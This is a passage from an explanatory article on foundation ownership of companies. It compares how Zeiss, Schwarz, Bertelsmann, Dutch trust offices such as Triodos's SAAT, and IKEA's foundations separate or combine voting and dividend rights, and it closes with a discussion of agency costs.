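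Dutzi criticizes the structure. He concludes that the founder and his family kept control of strategic decisions at Lidl despite the charity, and that family members sat on governing bodies throughout the group while outsiders rarely did. He also finds that the group made little use of ordinary internal checks such as advisory boards, and that the strongest external discipline was competition from other retailers. In his view, the complexity of such structures is partly deliberate because it brings regulatory advantages, such as having to disclose less.

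The slides give these conclusions without the supporting evidence, and they predate the handover to Chrzanowski. That handover partly answers the complaint about the family, since the office went to an employee rather than a relative, but it does not address the lack of outsiders. The disclosure point also needs a caveat, because Lidl produces consolidated accounts with an auditor's report. In Lidl's *Bestätigungsvermerk des unabhängigen Abschlussprüfers*, the auditor gave a qualified opinion on the accounts for the year to February 2025, accepting them subject to a stated reservation. Such accounts show how the business is doing, but not who casts the votes or on what terms.

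### Zeiss: one foundation with both rights

Sanders lists both Zeiss and Bosch as foundation-owned companies, but rightly uses only Bosch to illustrate the separation of votes from profits. The physicist and entrepreneur Ernst Abbe founded the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung in 1889, and since 1919 it has owned both Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. According to its statute (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024), it holds 100 percent of the shares in each company. The foundation therefore has both the votes and the dividends, so the arrangement is a division of labour inside one owner rather than a split between owners.

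Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Structure* explains that until 2004 Zeiss and Schott were legally part of the foundation, much as two departments are part of one firm. They had no shares, so there were no shareholder votes or dividends to separate. For some years after the war, when the foundation had to re-establish itself in West Germany, the managers of the two businesses also exercised the rights of the foundation's administration. They handed these rights to the state of Baden-Württemberg in 1959, according to the introduction to an older edition of the statute (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2021).

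The reform turned the two businesses into separate stock companies on 1 July 2004 and made the foundation their only shareholder. The foundation may not take on debts or liabilities for either company, and each company must stay financially independent of the other. Under the statute, one of three internal bodies votes the foundation's shares.

The Foundation Administration consists of the two ministers responsible for universities in Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia. They award the grants and appoint the three members of the Shareholder Council, which votes the shares and sets the dividend. Two national business associations each propose one member of the Council, and the ministers can reject a proposal or dismiss a member only for an important reason. The Council's chairman must sit on the supervisory boards of both companies and should chair them, while the other two members may not join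 either board. The third body, the Management Advisory Board, consists of the companies' executives, who advise but do not vote the shares.

As at Bosch, the people who spend the money are therefore different from the people who cast the votes, but at Zeiss they are much more closely connected. Bosch's charity has no part in choosing the partners of the trust, whereas the ministers choose all three members of the Zeiss Council. The ministers also have an interest in the dividend, because the statute directs grants in particular to universities in the states where the foundation and its companies are based. A minister who is short of money for laboratories could prefer a Council that pays out generously.

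The statute limits any such preference by tying the dividend to each group's equity ratio, the share of its balance sheet financed with its own money instead of debt.

| Equity ratio | Minimum payout (share of net profit) | Maximum payout (share of net profit) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | none | none |
| Over 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Over 25% | 3% | 7% |
| Over 30% | 4% | 10% |
| Over 35% | 4.5% | 12% |
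| Over 40% | 5% | 14% |

If Zeiss made a net profit of €400 million with an equity ratio of 45 percent, the Council could pay out €20–56 million. At 28 percent, the range would fall to €12–28 million, and at 20 percent there would be no dividend. Kögel and Berg recommended a guaranteed minimum for charities in a double foundation. Zeiss has such a minimum, as well as a ceiling that protects the companies from excessive payouts to their owner.

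The rules also leave the foundation with little to gain from a high market price for the companies, even though it owns them outright. It may sell shares in Zeiss or Schott, or admit outside investors, only to avert a threat to that company's existence, and every member of the Administration and the Council has to agree. Even then, the proceeds go to the threatened company or its sister company, not to research grants. If both companies ceased to operate in their fields, the foundation would have to dissolve and leave its assets to three towns and three universities. The foundation needs steady profits because its dividend rises and falls with them. Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Transparent Civil Society Initiative* reports €80 million in dividends for 2024/25, about four-fifths of the foundation's income.

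Keeping voting control and economic ownership in one body has a tax cost. The Zeiss foundation's permanent purposes include preserving its two companies, so it does not serve exclusively charitable ends and cannot have a charity's tax privileges. Bosch's executors gave up the charity's votes partly to keep those privileges. Zeiss shows that a large company can operate under a foundation that keeps both rights and forgoes the privileges.

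The internal division is also easier to undo than a separation between two owners. Since August 2024, if the two ministers cannot agree, either can eventually refer the matter to the Shareholder Council for a final decision. This includes decisions about grants, so the people who vote the shares could end up deciding how to spend the dividends. The ministers cannot use this route to change the statute, but they can amend it themselves if changed circumstances make a rule unworkable or contrary to the founder's intentions. The statute does not make the rules on who votes the shares unalterable.

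However, the ministers need approval from the authority that supervises foundations to amend it. Any employee of the two companies can challenge an amendment in court, as can Abbe's descendants living in Germany, up to the third generation. At Bosch, nobody outside the trust has such a clear right to defend the founder's rules.

### What each company took from Bosch

| | Bosch | Bertelsmann | Schwarz Group | Zeiss |
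|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital held by foundations or charities | 94% (Robert Bosch Stiftung alone) | 80.9% | 99.9% (2016) | 100% |
| Votes held by those bodies | none | none | none | all |
| Who casts the deciding votes | trust of ten partners | BVG, half of it family | trust company led by the group's head | council inside the foundation |
| Capital held by the vote-holders | 0.01% (2011) | 19.1%, through the family | 0.1% (2016) | none of their own |

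Schwarz copied the most. It uses the same two legal forms, with a charitable limited company holding the capital and a limited partnership holding the votes, and it also reduced the vote-holders' stake to almost nothing. But it did not keep the vote-holders separate from the managers, and it is much less open about who the vote-holders are.

Bertelsmann followed Bosch in having a charity without votes and a separate company that holds them, but did not adopt the principle that those who vote should have little to gain. The Mohns kept a fifth of the capital and half the seats in BVG, whereas Bosch's trust owns practically none of the company and can outvote the founder's family. The Zeiss foundation is decades older than Bosch's separation of votes from ownership, so it was not modelled on it. Like Bosch, Zeiss aims to keep the company off the market and puts different people in charge of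 grants and voting, but the foundation is the company's only owner.

Chrzanowski was a partner in Bosch's trust while he ran the Schwarz Group. He left the trust on 31 March 2026 because the two groups' businesses increasingly overlapped, and Bosch called his departure a precaution against possible conflicts of interest. His tiny share in the trust had given him no financial reason to favour Bosch, but his job at Schwarz might have given him a reason not to.

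## Dutch trust offices that keep the votes and pass on the dividends

Bosch's executors had to take the votes away from the charity's shares, but a Dutch company can leave its shares as they are and put a foundation between itself and its investors. The foundation, called a trust office (*stichting administratiekantoor*, or STAK), keeps the votes and issues depositary receipts to the investors. Most of the economic rights at Bosch belong to a single charity, while a trust office's receipts may be held by thousands of savers who bought them with their own money. At Triodos Bank, the value of those savers' receipts plunged.

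*Repurposing Institutions*, by De Jong, Jonker and colleagues, traces Dutch trust offices to the late seventeenth century, when they repackaged securities for administrative convenience and made foreign ones easier to trade. From the 1930s, their main purpose was to shield the directors of large companies from shareholders and hostile bids. *Certificering in de praktijk* (2022), an article for Dutch estate planners, describes how families also use trust offices to hold a private company's shares when several branches of the family own it, or when one generation hands it to the next.

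### From share to receipt

Houthoff's *Whitepaper Stichting*, a guide from a Dutch law firm, describes the usual steps. The founder sets up a Dutch foundation, or *stichting*. The company issues shares to the foundation, which issues one receipt to an investor for each share. The investor pays for the receipt, and the foundation passes the money to the company. The foundation is then the legal shareholder. If it holds 1,000 shares and the company pays a dividend of €2 a share, the foundation receives €2,000 and passes it on to the receipt-holders.

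A contract called the terms of administration governs the relationship between the trust office and the receipt-holders. Stuijt (2018), in *Certificering als beschermingsconstructie*, explains that the trust office writes the terms and that anyone who accepts a receipt accepts them. The terms can cap how many receipts one person may own, or specify when receipt-holders may call their own meeting.

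Holders also have some rights against the company if it cooperated in issuing the receipts. They can inspect the annual accounts, and attend and speak at the shareholders' meeting. Holders with 3 percent of the capital can put an item on the meeting's agenda. Those with a large enough stake can also ask a court to order an inquiry into the company, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Quoted 140*.

Whether a holder can exchange a receipt for the underlying share depends on the receipt's terms. In 2018 four companies in Amsterdam's two main share indices had trust offices, two in each index. Of these, Unilever let holders exchange their receipts at any time. ABN AMRO's trust office could cancel receipts only with the consent of the bank and its largest shareholder, NLFI, which manages the Dutch state's stake. A trust office that serves as a takeover defence almost always rules out exchange or decides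 itself whether to allow it.

Holders who want to abolish such an arrangement are unlikely to succeed. Stuijt knows of only one successful claim against a trust office whose terms excluded exchange, in a 1995 case. That office existed to ensure that the shares were voted as a block, but a single holder had since bought out all the others, so they would have been voted that way without it.

Holders could instead propose a change to the company's articles. Stuijt thinks the company would have to put the proposal to a vote, but admits the courts have not settled this. A court in The Hague was unsympathetic in 1982, reasoning that people who buy receipts know the receipts give them no control, although it left room for an exception if the company's leaders were failing. Even if the proposal reached a vote, the trust office might try to take back the voting rights and defeat it.

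### When the trust office must hand over the votes

Under Dutch law, holders of receipts for a listed company's shares can take over the votes from the trust office by requesting a proxy. Article 118a of the company code, in the Dutch senate's edition (Eerste Kamer, *Burgerlijk Wetboek Boek 2*, 2011), covers receipts that the company helped to issue and that trade on a stock exchange or similar platform. A holder who asks for a proxy must receive one and can then vote the underlying shares freely at the coming meeting, and the trust office cannot vote those shares as well.

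It may refuse or withdraw a proxy in three situations, which Dutch lawyers call "wartime":

- Someone has made or announced a bid that the company has not agreed to, or there is good reason to expect one.
- One holder, or a group acting together, has at least 25 percent of the capital.
- The trust office judges that the holder's vote would seriously conflict with the interests of the company and its business.

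The last ground is the broadest, because it starts from the trust office's own opinion. The office must give its reasons, and a court can review them. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2003, in a case about the property company Rodamco North America, that a defence must be reasonable and proportionate, and that a company cannot normally keep it up indefinitely. Stuijt found no case of a holder suing for a refused proxy, so it was unclear how strictly a court would apply this test.

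Listed companies also have a governance code, the latest version of which is the Dutch Corporate Governance Code Monitoring Committee's *The Dutch Corporate Governance Code 2025* (2025). The code is much less favourable to trust offices than the law is.

| | Civil Code | Governance code |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for an ordinary meeting | on request | on request |
| Proxy during a hostile bid | trust office may refuse | on request |
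| Company insiders on the trust office's board | allowed, but the office loses its power to refuse if they have a majority | not allowed |
| Receipts as a takeover defence | allowed, within limits set by the courts | not allowed |

The code also lets the trust office's board choose its own new members after advertising the vacancy, and lets receipt-holders recommend candidates. The board should put the receipt-holders' interests first and take the company's into account.

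The law overrides the code where the two conflict. The Dutch Corporate Governance Code Monitoring Committee explains that a company must comply or give its reasons for deviating. Stuijt considers it enough to state in the annual report that the company follows the law on this point. In a memorandum published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government once proposed deleting the wartime exception, but it was still in the code in 2011 and trust offices still rely on it. Chambers' *Shareholders' Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*, a guide for lawyers, lists receipts among the common Dutch defences against hostile shareholders.

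In the earlier example, the council held all 100 votes under depositary receipts. If the company were listed in Amsterdam, the investors could claim those votes for any ordinary meeting. The council would still defeat the rival's bid, because a hostile bid is one of the situations in which it can refuse to give the investors the votes.

### Continuity, mission and empty meetings

The original argument for trust offices in listed companies was low turnout at shareholder meetings. If holders of only a fifth of the shares attend, someone with 11 percent of all shares has a majority. A trust office prevents such chance majorities by voting all the shares whose votes nobody else has claimed, and the governance code accepts this purpose. But Unilever addressed the same problem while letting any holder exchange receipts for shares, so low turnout is a poor reason to withhold votes from holders who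 want to use them.

Defenders also argue that the arrangement provides continuity. A bidder who buys every receipt still has no votes if the trust office refuses to hand them over, which is why Stuijt ranks the arrangement among the most effective defences in Dutch law. Investors object that it is permanent, so it protects bad managers as well as good ones. The Supreme Court's test partly addresses this objection by limiting how long a trust office can withhold the votes, but the trust office itself remains in place.

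Protecting the mission is a stronger argument for a trust office when a company has unusual aims. Shareholders with full votes could drop a costly mission as soon as a majority preferred higher profits, and a trust office can have a duty to stop them. The receipt-holders then bear the cost, while people with no money in the company decide what the mission requires.

Investors most fear entrenchment, in which managers use a friendly trust office to keep their jobs. The history that De Jong and colleagues describe gives them good reason. Defenders can answer that the law now denies the wartime power to any trust office in which the company's current or former directors, employees and regular advisers have a majority. Insiders in the minority may not vote on whether to use it. These rules exclude the obvious cases, but a trust office board that picks its own members can still be loyal to the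 managers even if none of its members is a former director of the company.

### Triodos Bank: holders who could neither vote nor sell

Triodos, founded in 1980, lends only to businesses and charities that it considers socially or ecologically useful. All its shares belong to a trust office called SAAT, which weighs the interests of the receipt-holders, the bank and its mission, whereas under the governance code the receipt-holders would come first. SAAT also limited the influence of large investors by barring anyone from owning more than 10 percent of the roughly 14 million receipts or casting more than 1,000 votes at a meeting of receipt-holders.

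Investors without votes can normally sell if they dislike how others run the company, but holders of Triodos receipts could not rely on this. According to *Triodos Bank*, an encyclopedia entry, sellers came to outnumber buyers, mainly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and trading stopped. When it resumed on 5 July 2023, on a platform run by Captin, few receipts changed hands. The price was €31 a year later. Holders organised in the Netherlands, Spain and Germany, and the dispute led to litigation.

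The platform failed partly because, as SAAT (2024) reported, opening a trading account proved harder than expected and investors were less willing to take the extra step. SAAT had pressed the bank to review the platform and wanted a plan with clear deadlines before the annual meeting in May 2024. Days before that meeting, the bank decided to seek a stock exchange listing (Dutch News, *Ethical bank Triodos plans Amsterdam stock exchange listing*, 2024). So a trust office with no money at stake did act for investors who had lost money, but only after their anger prompted it.

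In January 2025 Triodos offered compensation of €10 a receipt to people who had owned receipts on 28 June 2023. Dutch News' *Ethical bank Triodos offers settlement to angry DR holders* (2025) reported a provision of €101 million before tax for this, which left the bank close to breaking even for 2024 and without a final dividend. The offer was part of a package agreed with SCTB, the Dutch holders' foundation, and anyone who accepted had to give up all legal claims, according to Triodos Bank (2025). Triodos Bank later told holders that they had registered 11.7 million receipts, or 82.4 percent, which implies payments of about €117 million.

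The compensation was odd because it came from the bank, which the receipt-holders already owned economically. Those who had kept their receipts were partly paying themselves, and anyone who had bought since June 2023 was helping to pay the earlier owners. SAAT's board had no economic stake, so it bore none of the cost.

Triodos listed its receipts on Euronext Amsterdam on 18 June 2025. At the reference price of €30, the bank was worth €434 million, according to Euronext (2025). The bank issued no new shares, so the listing raised no capital, but it gave existing holders a place to sell.

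### What became of SAAT's votes

On the day of the listing, SAAT still formally held all 14,467,056 shares and the same number of votes, according to AFM's *Stichting Administratiekantoor Aandelen Triodos Bank* (2025), an entry in the Dutch financial regulator's register. But it had given up most of its say two years earlier. On 23 March 2023, receipt-holders approved a policy that let them vote for themselves at the bank's shareholders' meeting, with one vote for each receipt.

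At the annual meeting in May 2025, SAAT voted on behalf of 13.2 percent of the receipts, according to SAAT (2025). It followed the holders' instructions for 12.1 percent and used its own judgement for the other 1.1 percent.

The law can explain only part of this change, which looks like a control body giving way to angry investors. Receipts that trade on a platform such as Captin's carry a right to a proxy, so once trading moved there, SAAT would have had to hand over votes on request anyway. But SAAT went further than the law requires. Article 118a lets the trust office vote the shares of holders who do not ask for a proxy, while SAAT (2025) votes only for those who have expressly authorised it.

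SAAT had also lost its holders' confidence. SAAT's *General Meeting of Depository Receipt Holders 15 April 2024* (2024) records that in February 2024 they rejected its plan to modernise its own governance. SAAT then considered ending the trust office and giving preference shares to a protective foundation. It put its proposals to the holders again in March 2025. In the *Draft Notes of the Meeting of Depository Receipt Holders* (2025), SAAT's chairman, Alexander Rinnooy Kan, attributes the earlier defeat partly to the mood towards banks and perhaps towards SAAT.

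The holders disagreed about what to do next. SCTB wanted to abolish the limits on large holdings because simpler rules would attract buyers and help the price recover. A lawyer for a group of small Belgian holders argued that the limits had protected Triodos in the financial crisis and that removing them would turn it into an ordinary bank. SCTB's side won easily, but only 4.83 percent of the possible votes were represented, according to Triodos Bank's *Voting results SAAT meeting on 7 March 2025* (2025), so the result is weak evidence of what most holders wanted. The 1,000-vote limit, which still applied that day, reduced this figure.

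SAAT's board had no dividends to lose, but the valuation still affected its standing, because it needed the cooperation of people whose savings had shrunk and who could reject its proposals. Bosch's trust has never faced similar pressure, because the charity that receives the dividends did not buy its stake as an investment and works closely with the company. Separating votes from dividends gives the vote-holders less independence when the dividends belong to thousands of people who can organise than when they belong to one such charity.

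SAAT can still suspend voting rights in exceptional circumstances such as a hostile takeover. In 2026 it announced that it would focus on this role and on voting for holders who ask it to, and that it would stop holding meetings of receipt-holders. Its board now chooses its own new members. The holders approved this change in March 2025, along with ending the 1,000-vote limit and the 10 percent cap. The Dutch central bank must still approve any holding above 10 percent.

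One holder at that meeting worried that a bidder would need to win over only a couple of SAAT's directors, and recalled small Belgian banks whose directors had taken money to sell. Rinnooy Kan replied that he could not promise this would never happen, which was why SAAT's board had to be independent of both the bank and the receipt-holders.

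## IKEA's foundations

A Dutch foundation can also own a company outright, without depositary receipts or outside investors. Stichting INGKA Foundation has all the shares, votes and dividends of Ingka, the group that runs most of the world's IKEA stores. Ingka pays a separate group, Inter IKEA, which belongs to a different foundation, for the right to use the IKEA name. IKEA therefore divides its business between two groups but, unlike Bosch, keeps the votes and dividend rights in each group together.

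Ingvar Kamprad founded IKEA in Sweden in 1943 as a mail-order business. In the early 1980s he turned it into a franchise, in which a brand's owner lets other companies use the brand for a fee. Most of the stores went to Ingka, and the trademarks and know-how went to Inter IKEA.

### The two groups and their owners

Kamprad transferred Ingka to INGKA Foundation in 1982 to secure a long life for the business, according to Ingka Holding's *Annual report for Financial Year 2025* (2025). INGKA Foundation has a charitable purpose, but it funds a second foundation, the IKEA Foundation, which chooses the grants. Ingka Group's *How we are organised* shows a third, Stichting IMAS Foundation, which manages financial assets.

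Interogo Foundation, established in Liechtenstein in 1989, owned Inter IKEA, the franchise side of IKEA, until 31 August 2023. In a split announced by Inter IKEA Group, a new Inter IKEA Foundation then took over the IKEA business, while Interogo kept the investments.

| Foundation | Role | What it may spend money on |
|---|---|---|
| INGKA Foundation | owns Ingka (the stores) | charity, by funding the IKEA Foundation |
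| IKEA Foundation | makes grants | work on poverty and climate change |
| Inter IKEA Foundation | owns Inter IKEA (the brand) | the independence and long life of the IKEA concept |
| Interogo Foundation | owns an investment business | the same aim, through a financial reserve |

Interogo Foundation's *In brief* describes the reserve as being for "rainy days", in case the IKEA concept ever faces very serious trouble. *Foundation Ownership at IKEA* (2023), a Copenhagen Business School case study, reports that Kamprad sometimes called the reserve the "piggy bank". The case also describes a third group, Ikano, which belongs to the Kamprad family and runs IKEA stores in Southeast Asia alongside other businesses.

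### From a sale to a grant

In the year to August 2025, Ingka's stores sold goods worth €39.0 billion. For every €100 customers spend before sales tax, Ingka owes Inter IKEA a €3 franchise fee. Most of the other €97 pays for the furniture, staff and buildings.

Ingka's net profit that year was €1,411 million, or 3.4 percent of its revenue. The profit includes rent from its shopping centres and returns on its investments, so the stores alone earned less. Ingka reinvests 85 percent of the profit and pays the rest to INGKA Foundation.

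| Step | Per €100 | Whole group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise fee to Inter IKEA | €3.00 | about €1,170m |
| Ingka's net profit | €3.40 | €1,411m |
| Kept in Ingka | €2.89 | about €1,199m |
| Dividend to INGKA Foundation | €0.51 | about €212m |

The last step is grantmaking by the IKEA Foundation, which gave €349 million through 119 partners in 2024. That was well above the dividend in the table, and further above the €121 million that Ingka actually paid out in its 2025 financial year, which matches 15 percent of the previous year's low profit. The foundations presumably made up the difference from their own financial assets.

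Much more money goes up the other chain, to Inter IKEA Foundation. According to Inter IKEA Group's *FY25 financial results*, the group collected €1.320 billion in franchise fees from all operators and €24.860 billion from selling goods, mostly wholesale to the same operators. Its net profit was €1.496 billion. The group put its dividend to the foundation at €1.4 billion, more than 90 percent of that profit.

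The two groups therefore paid about €1.6 billion in dividends for 2025, of which only about 13 percent went to the charitable side. The rest went to a foundation whose purpose is to keep IKEA independent and in existence. Ingka is right that its own profit can go only to the business or to charity, but that restriction covers only Ingka's half of IKEA.

Ingka's companies designed the product range and managed much of the supply until Inter IKEA bought these activities on 31 August 2016. Profits from them since then belong to Inter IKEA's side, which has no charitable purpose. Inter IKEA now also sets the wholesale prices that Ingka pays. An increase of 1 percent would cost the operators roughly €250 million a year, which is more than Ingka's entire dividend to its foundation.

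The results for the year to August 2026 are less complete. IKEA's worldwide sales fell by 1.8 percent to €43.8 billion, the third annual fall in a row, according to Dagens PS's *Minskad försäljning för Ikea* (2026). But Ingka's net profit rose, according to Teraz.sk's *Prevádzkovateľ Ikea zvýšil vo finančnom roku 2026 čistý zisk* (2026), so the next dividend should be higher if the 15 percent rule holds.

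### Who controls the foundations

INGKA Foundation has five board members, each with one vote. The Kamprad family may hold up to two of the seats, an arrangement the foundation describes as involvement without control. Jonas and Peter Kamprad now fill both. The earlier Copenhagen case study recorded only one family member on the board.

In its account of its governance, the foundation names its directors but does not say how they are appointed. If the directors choose their own successors, as the partners in Bosch's trust do, two family members would need only one ally to decide who joins the board.

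INGKA Foundation's board says it takes no part in managing or supervising Ingka. The foundation's *Ownership of INGKA Group* assigns those tasks to two boards at Ingka Holding, the group's parent company. But the foundation is the only shareholder, and under Dutch law the shareholders' meeting normally appoints the supervisory board, so the foundation could change its policy of staying out of the business.

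In Liechtenstein, Kamprad kept some control over appointments for much longer. Until 2013 he sat on Interogo Foundation's Advisory Council and had the right to appoint its members. He then gave up both, according to Interogo Foundation, and each departing member has since nominated a successor, on whom the council votes. According to Wikipedia's *Inter IKEA Foundation*, the council appoints Interogo's board, and as of 2020 the Kamprad family could not hold a majority on the council. The family had one of the seven seats at the time of the Copenhagen case study.

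The family's financial rights are even narrower. INGKA Foundation may not spend money for the Kamprads' benefit, except for "moderate and reasonable" pay for those who serve on its board or committees. Neither of the Liechtenstein foundations can have an individual beneficiary, and Interogo Foundation's *Enterprise Foundation* describes the limits on the foundation's spending as irrevocable. However, the Wikipedia entry reports that the foundation could become a company or a trust if circumstances changed and the conversion served its interests.

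These rules prevent gifts to the family but not trade with its businesses. In its 2025 financial year, Ingka completed the purchase of Ikano Bank, which the Copenhagen case study had listed among the family group's businesses. A purchase at a fair price breaks no rule, but it gives the family an interest in what Ingka pays, and two family members sit on the board of Ingka's owner.

### What IKEA separates

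IKEA's brand and its shops belong to different companies with different owners. INGKA Foundation owns the shops, but a separate foundation, the IKEA Foundation, chooses the grants.

Neither foundation separates votes from dividends. In the earlier example of a council and outside investors, an IKEA-style council would hold all 100 units of capital and all the votes, and would receive the whole €1,000, but someone else would own the brand name.

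Inter IKEA owns the IKEA name, which gives it power over Ingka even though it holds no Ingka shares. It chooses who may run IKEA stores and requires them to follow its retail system. A rival that acquired Ingka would still need Inter IKEA's permission to call the stores IKEA. Inter IKEA can therefore defend a company through contracts rather than by withholding votes from investors, as a Dutch trust office does.

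However, Inter IKEA could hardly withdraw Ingka's licence under the contract without severely reducing its own income, because Ingka makes nearly nine-tenths of IKEA's retail sales. The power to withdraw a licence is more useful against a small operator that lets its stores decline.

The two groups' interests also differ slightly, because Inter IKEA's fee depends on sales while Ingka's dividend depends on profit. Suppose Ingka cut its prices so deeply that sales rose by €2 billion but its profit disappeared. Inter IKEA would collect another €60 million in fees, and Ingka would have no profit from which to pay INGKA Foundation a dividend.

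IKEA's separation of ownership from grant-making is closer to Bosch's, because the people who make the grants do not vote the shares. But INGKA Foundation, unlike Bosch's trust, also collects the dividend that pays for its charitable purpose. Its board therefore has to weigh the stores' needs against the charity's, the conflict Kögel and Berg wanted to avoid.

So far, Ingka seems to put investment in its stores ahead of dividends to its foundation. Ingka and Bosch each have €48.4 billion in equity. Ingka's dividend for 2025 was about 0.4 percent of that, compared with 0.6 percent at Bosch. INGKA Foundation took the smaller share even though it holds all the votes. This is one company in one year, and Bosch's dividend was unusually high. Still, it suggests that a board that sees itself as a long-term owner may leave most of the profit in the business whether or not it has the power to take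 more.

INGKA Foundation receives less money from Ingka after a bad year. Ingka paid it €226 million in the 2024 financial year and €121 million in the next, after profit had fallen. The foundation has less reason to watch Ingka's market value, because Ingka is not listed on the stock market and the foundation exists to provide it with long-term ownership. Its valuation dependence is therefore mostly dependence on profits. That would still matter if the owner were meant to restrain the company, since restraint that cost Ingka €100 million in profit would cost the charity €15 million.

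### Tax, secrecy and the family

The Economist concluded in *Flat-pack accounting* (2006) that this structure minimized tax and disclosure, rewarded the Kamprad family and made IKEA immune to takeover. It valued INGKA Foundation at $36 billion, which would have made it the world's richest charity, and found it one of the least generous. IKEA refused to tell the magazine who owned the franchise business. The owner was Interogo Foundation, whose council members Kamprad still had the right to appoint.

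IKEA is unlikely to dispute the point about takeovers, since independence is a declared aim of its foundations. The complaint about generosity is somewhat weaker now that grants have reached €349 million a year, although that is only about 0.7 percent of Ingka's equity. The complaint about secrecy is also weaker, because both groups now publish their owners' names and main financial results.

Tax has caused more lasting trouble. In February 2016 the Greens in the European Parliament published a report estimating that IKEA had avoided about €1 billion in tax between 2009 and 2014, largely by moving the stores' fees through countries that taxed them lightly. Two months later the European Commission asked the Dutch government for its tax agreements with Inter IKEA. In December 2017 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether the agreements amounted to state aid, an advantage that a government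 gives only to some companies. The inquiry covers Inter IKEA's taxes but not Ingka's.

The European Commission's *Possible State aid in favour of Inter IKEA* (2017) describes where the stores' franchise fees went. The stores paid their 3 percent to Inter IKEA Systems, a Dutch company. From 2006, that company owed 70 percent of its franchise income to a sister company in Luxembourg, which owned the trademarks and other rights. Of the €3 on a €100 sale, roughly €2.10 went to Luxembourg, where a special regime for holding companies left it untaxed. The Dutch tax authorities had agreed in 2006 to a method that indirectly set the payment to the Luxembourg company.

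Luxembourg's special regime expired at the end of 2010. The Dutch company then bought the rights, for €11.8 billion according to Inter IKEA, with a loan from within the group. In a second ruling, in 2011, the Netherlands accepted both the price and the deduction of interest on the loan. The Commission doubted that unrelated companies would have agreed to the same licence fee or the same price. If either was too high, the Netherlands had allowed Inter IKEA to report too little profit there.

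The European Commission raised these doubts when it opened the case, before reaching any findings. It extended the inquiry in April 2020, and Inter IKEA Group (2023) still described it as pending in its November tax report. In similar cases, EU courts annulled the Commission's decisions against tax rulings for Amazon, Fiat and Starbucks. Reuters' *EU closes investigations into Amazon, Starbucks and Fiat tax rulings* (2024) reported that the Commission closed all three investigations in November 2024 and confirmed that the companies had received no selective advantage. Those judgments don't settle the IKEA case, which depends on its own licence fee and purchase price.

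Inter IKEA's general answer is that it follows "both the letter and the spirit" of tax law. Inter IKEA Group's *Our Approach to Tax* says that tax plays a part in business decisions, but that each decision starts with what is good for customers, employees and the business. The group's recent figures are better evidence than its principles. For the year to August 2026, its *Effective tax rate* reports a tax charge of €382 million on a pre-tax profit of €1,782 million, or 21.4 percent. The brand now belongs to the Dutch company, and the group's *Country-by-Country Report* shows €739 million of profit in the Netherlands and €228 million of tax paid there. The franchise income no longer goes untaxed in Luxembourg, but that does not answer the Commission's questions about the earlier years or the price of the rights.

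## The case for keeping votes and ownership together

People who want votes and economic rights to stay in one body argue that an owner who loses money from bad decisions has a reason to prevent them. When Ingka's profit falls, for example, INGKA Foundation receives a smaller dividend. The partners in Bosch's voting trust, however, lose almost nothing when Bosch does badly. Critics of separation would say that the partners' diligence therefore depends on their character, which a founder can't guarantee in people who will take office in fifty years.

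### Agency costs and the wedge

Economists treat a company's managers as agents who run it on behalf of its owners. But managers also have their own aims, such as a quiet life, a bigger company to run or jobs for their friends. "Agency costs" are what the owners lose because of those aims, plus what they spend guarding against them. The usual safeguards are shareholders who can vote managers out, bidders who can take over a badly run company, and pay that rises with profit.

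A controller with most of the votes but little of the capital blocks the first two safeguards. It is also an agent, because most of the money at risk belongs to other people. The gap between the controller's share of the votes and its share of the economic rights is called the wedge.

Suppose a company could buy a football club for €100 million and never earn any of it back. The pleasure of owning a club is worth €5 million to the person who controls the company. If she has 10 percent of the capital, the purchase costs her €10 million, so she refuses. If she has 3 percent, it costs her €3 million, so she buys the club and the other shareholders lose €97 million. In general, she gains from any project whose private benefit to her is greater than its cost multiplied by her share of the capital.

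The same calculation explains why a controller may fail to act. Replacing a failing chief executive might add €100 million to the company's value, but the work, quarrels and lost friendships might be as unwelcome to the controller as losing €5 million. She replaces him if she owns 10 percent of the capital, because her share of the gain is €10 million, but leaves him in place if she owns 3 percent and would gain only €3 million. A controller with no capital gains nothing by acting, and managers can win her over with a little flattery or a small favour.

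A foundation that holds both voting and economic rights can still have a much larger share of the votes than of the ownership. According to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has 77.3 percent of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but 28.1 percent of the shares. The Carlsberg Foundation has almost the same percentages in the brewer Carlsberg, according to its *Årsrapport 2025* (2026).

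| Control body | Votes | Capital | Its part of a €100 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| INGKA Foundation | 100% | 100% | €100 million |
| Carlsberg Foundation | 77.5% | 30.0% | €30 million |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77.3% | 28.1% | €28 million |
| Bosch's trust | 93% | 0.01% (2011) | €10,000 |

The two Danish foundations supply less than a third of the capital, but they would still notice the price of the football club.

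An ownership stake is a weaker incentive for a foundation than for a person, because the foundation bears any loss and its directors do not. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) found that directors of Danish foundations received a fixed fee averaging a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned. A tenth of the foundation directors received nothing. At the Carlsberg Foundation, two of the five board members own Carlsberg shares, one holding 400 and the other 100. At the 2025 dividend of 27 kroner a share, those holdings paid about €1,450 and €360.

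Ownership gives a foundation's directors a duty and some pride in the result, but hardly any personal incentive. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, points out that the directors are legally responsible for the foundation's money and that a successful company gives them more to donate and more prestige. The partners who control Bosch's votes also gain prestige when the company succeeds, but the money belongs to a charity they don't run.

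### A control body that answers to nobody

The objection to an idle or partisan controller is more serious if nobody can remove it. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, the members of a typical Danish foundation board choose their own successors. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the board, and no bidder can buy control against its will. The public supervisor checks only legality, and private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement.

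All of this applies equally to a foundation with a large stake and a voting trust with none. Giving the control body capital doesn't give anyone the power to dismiss it. Defenders of ownership can reply that people will at least complain when the body does its job badly. If the Carlsberg Foundation supervises the brewery badly, its grants shrink, and the researchers who depend on them will ask why.

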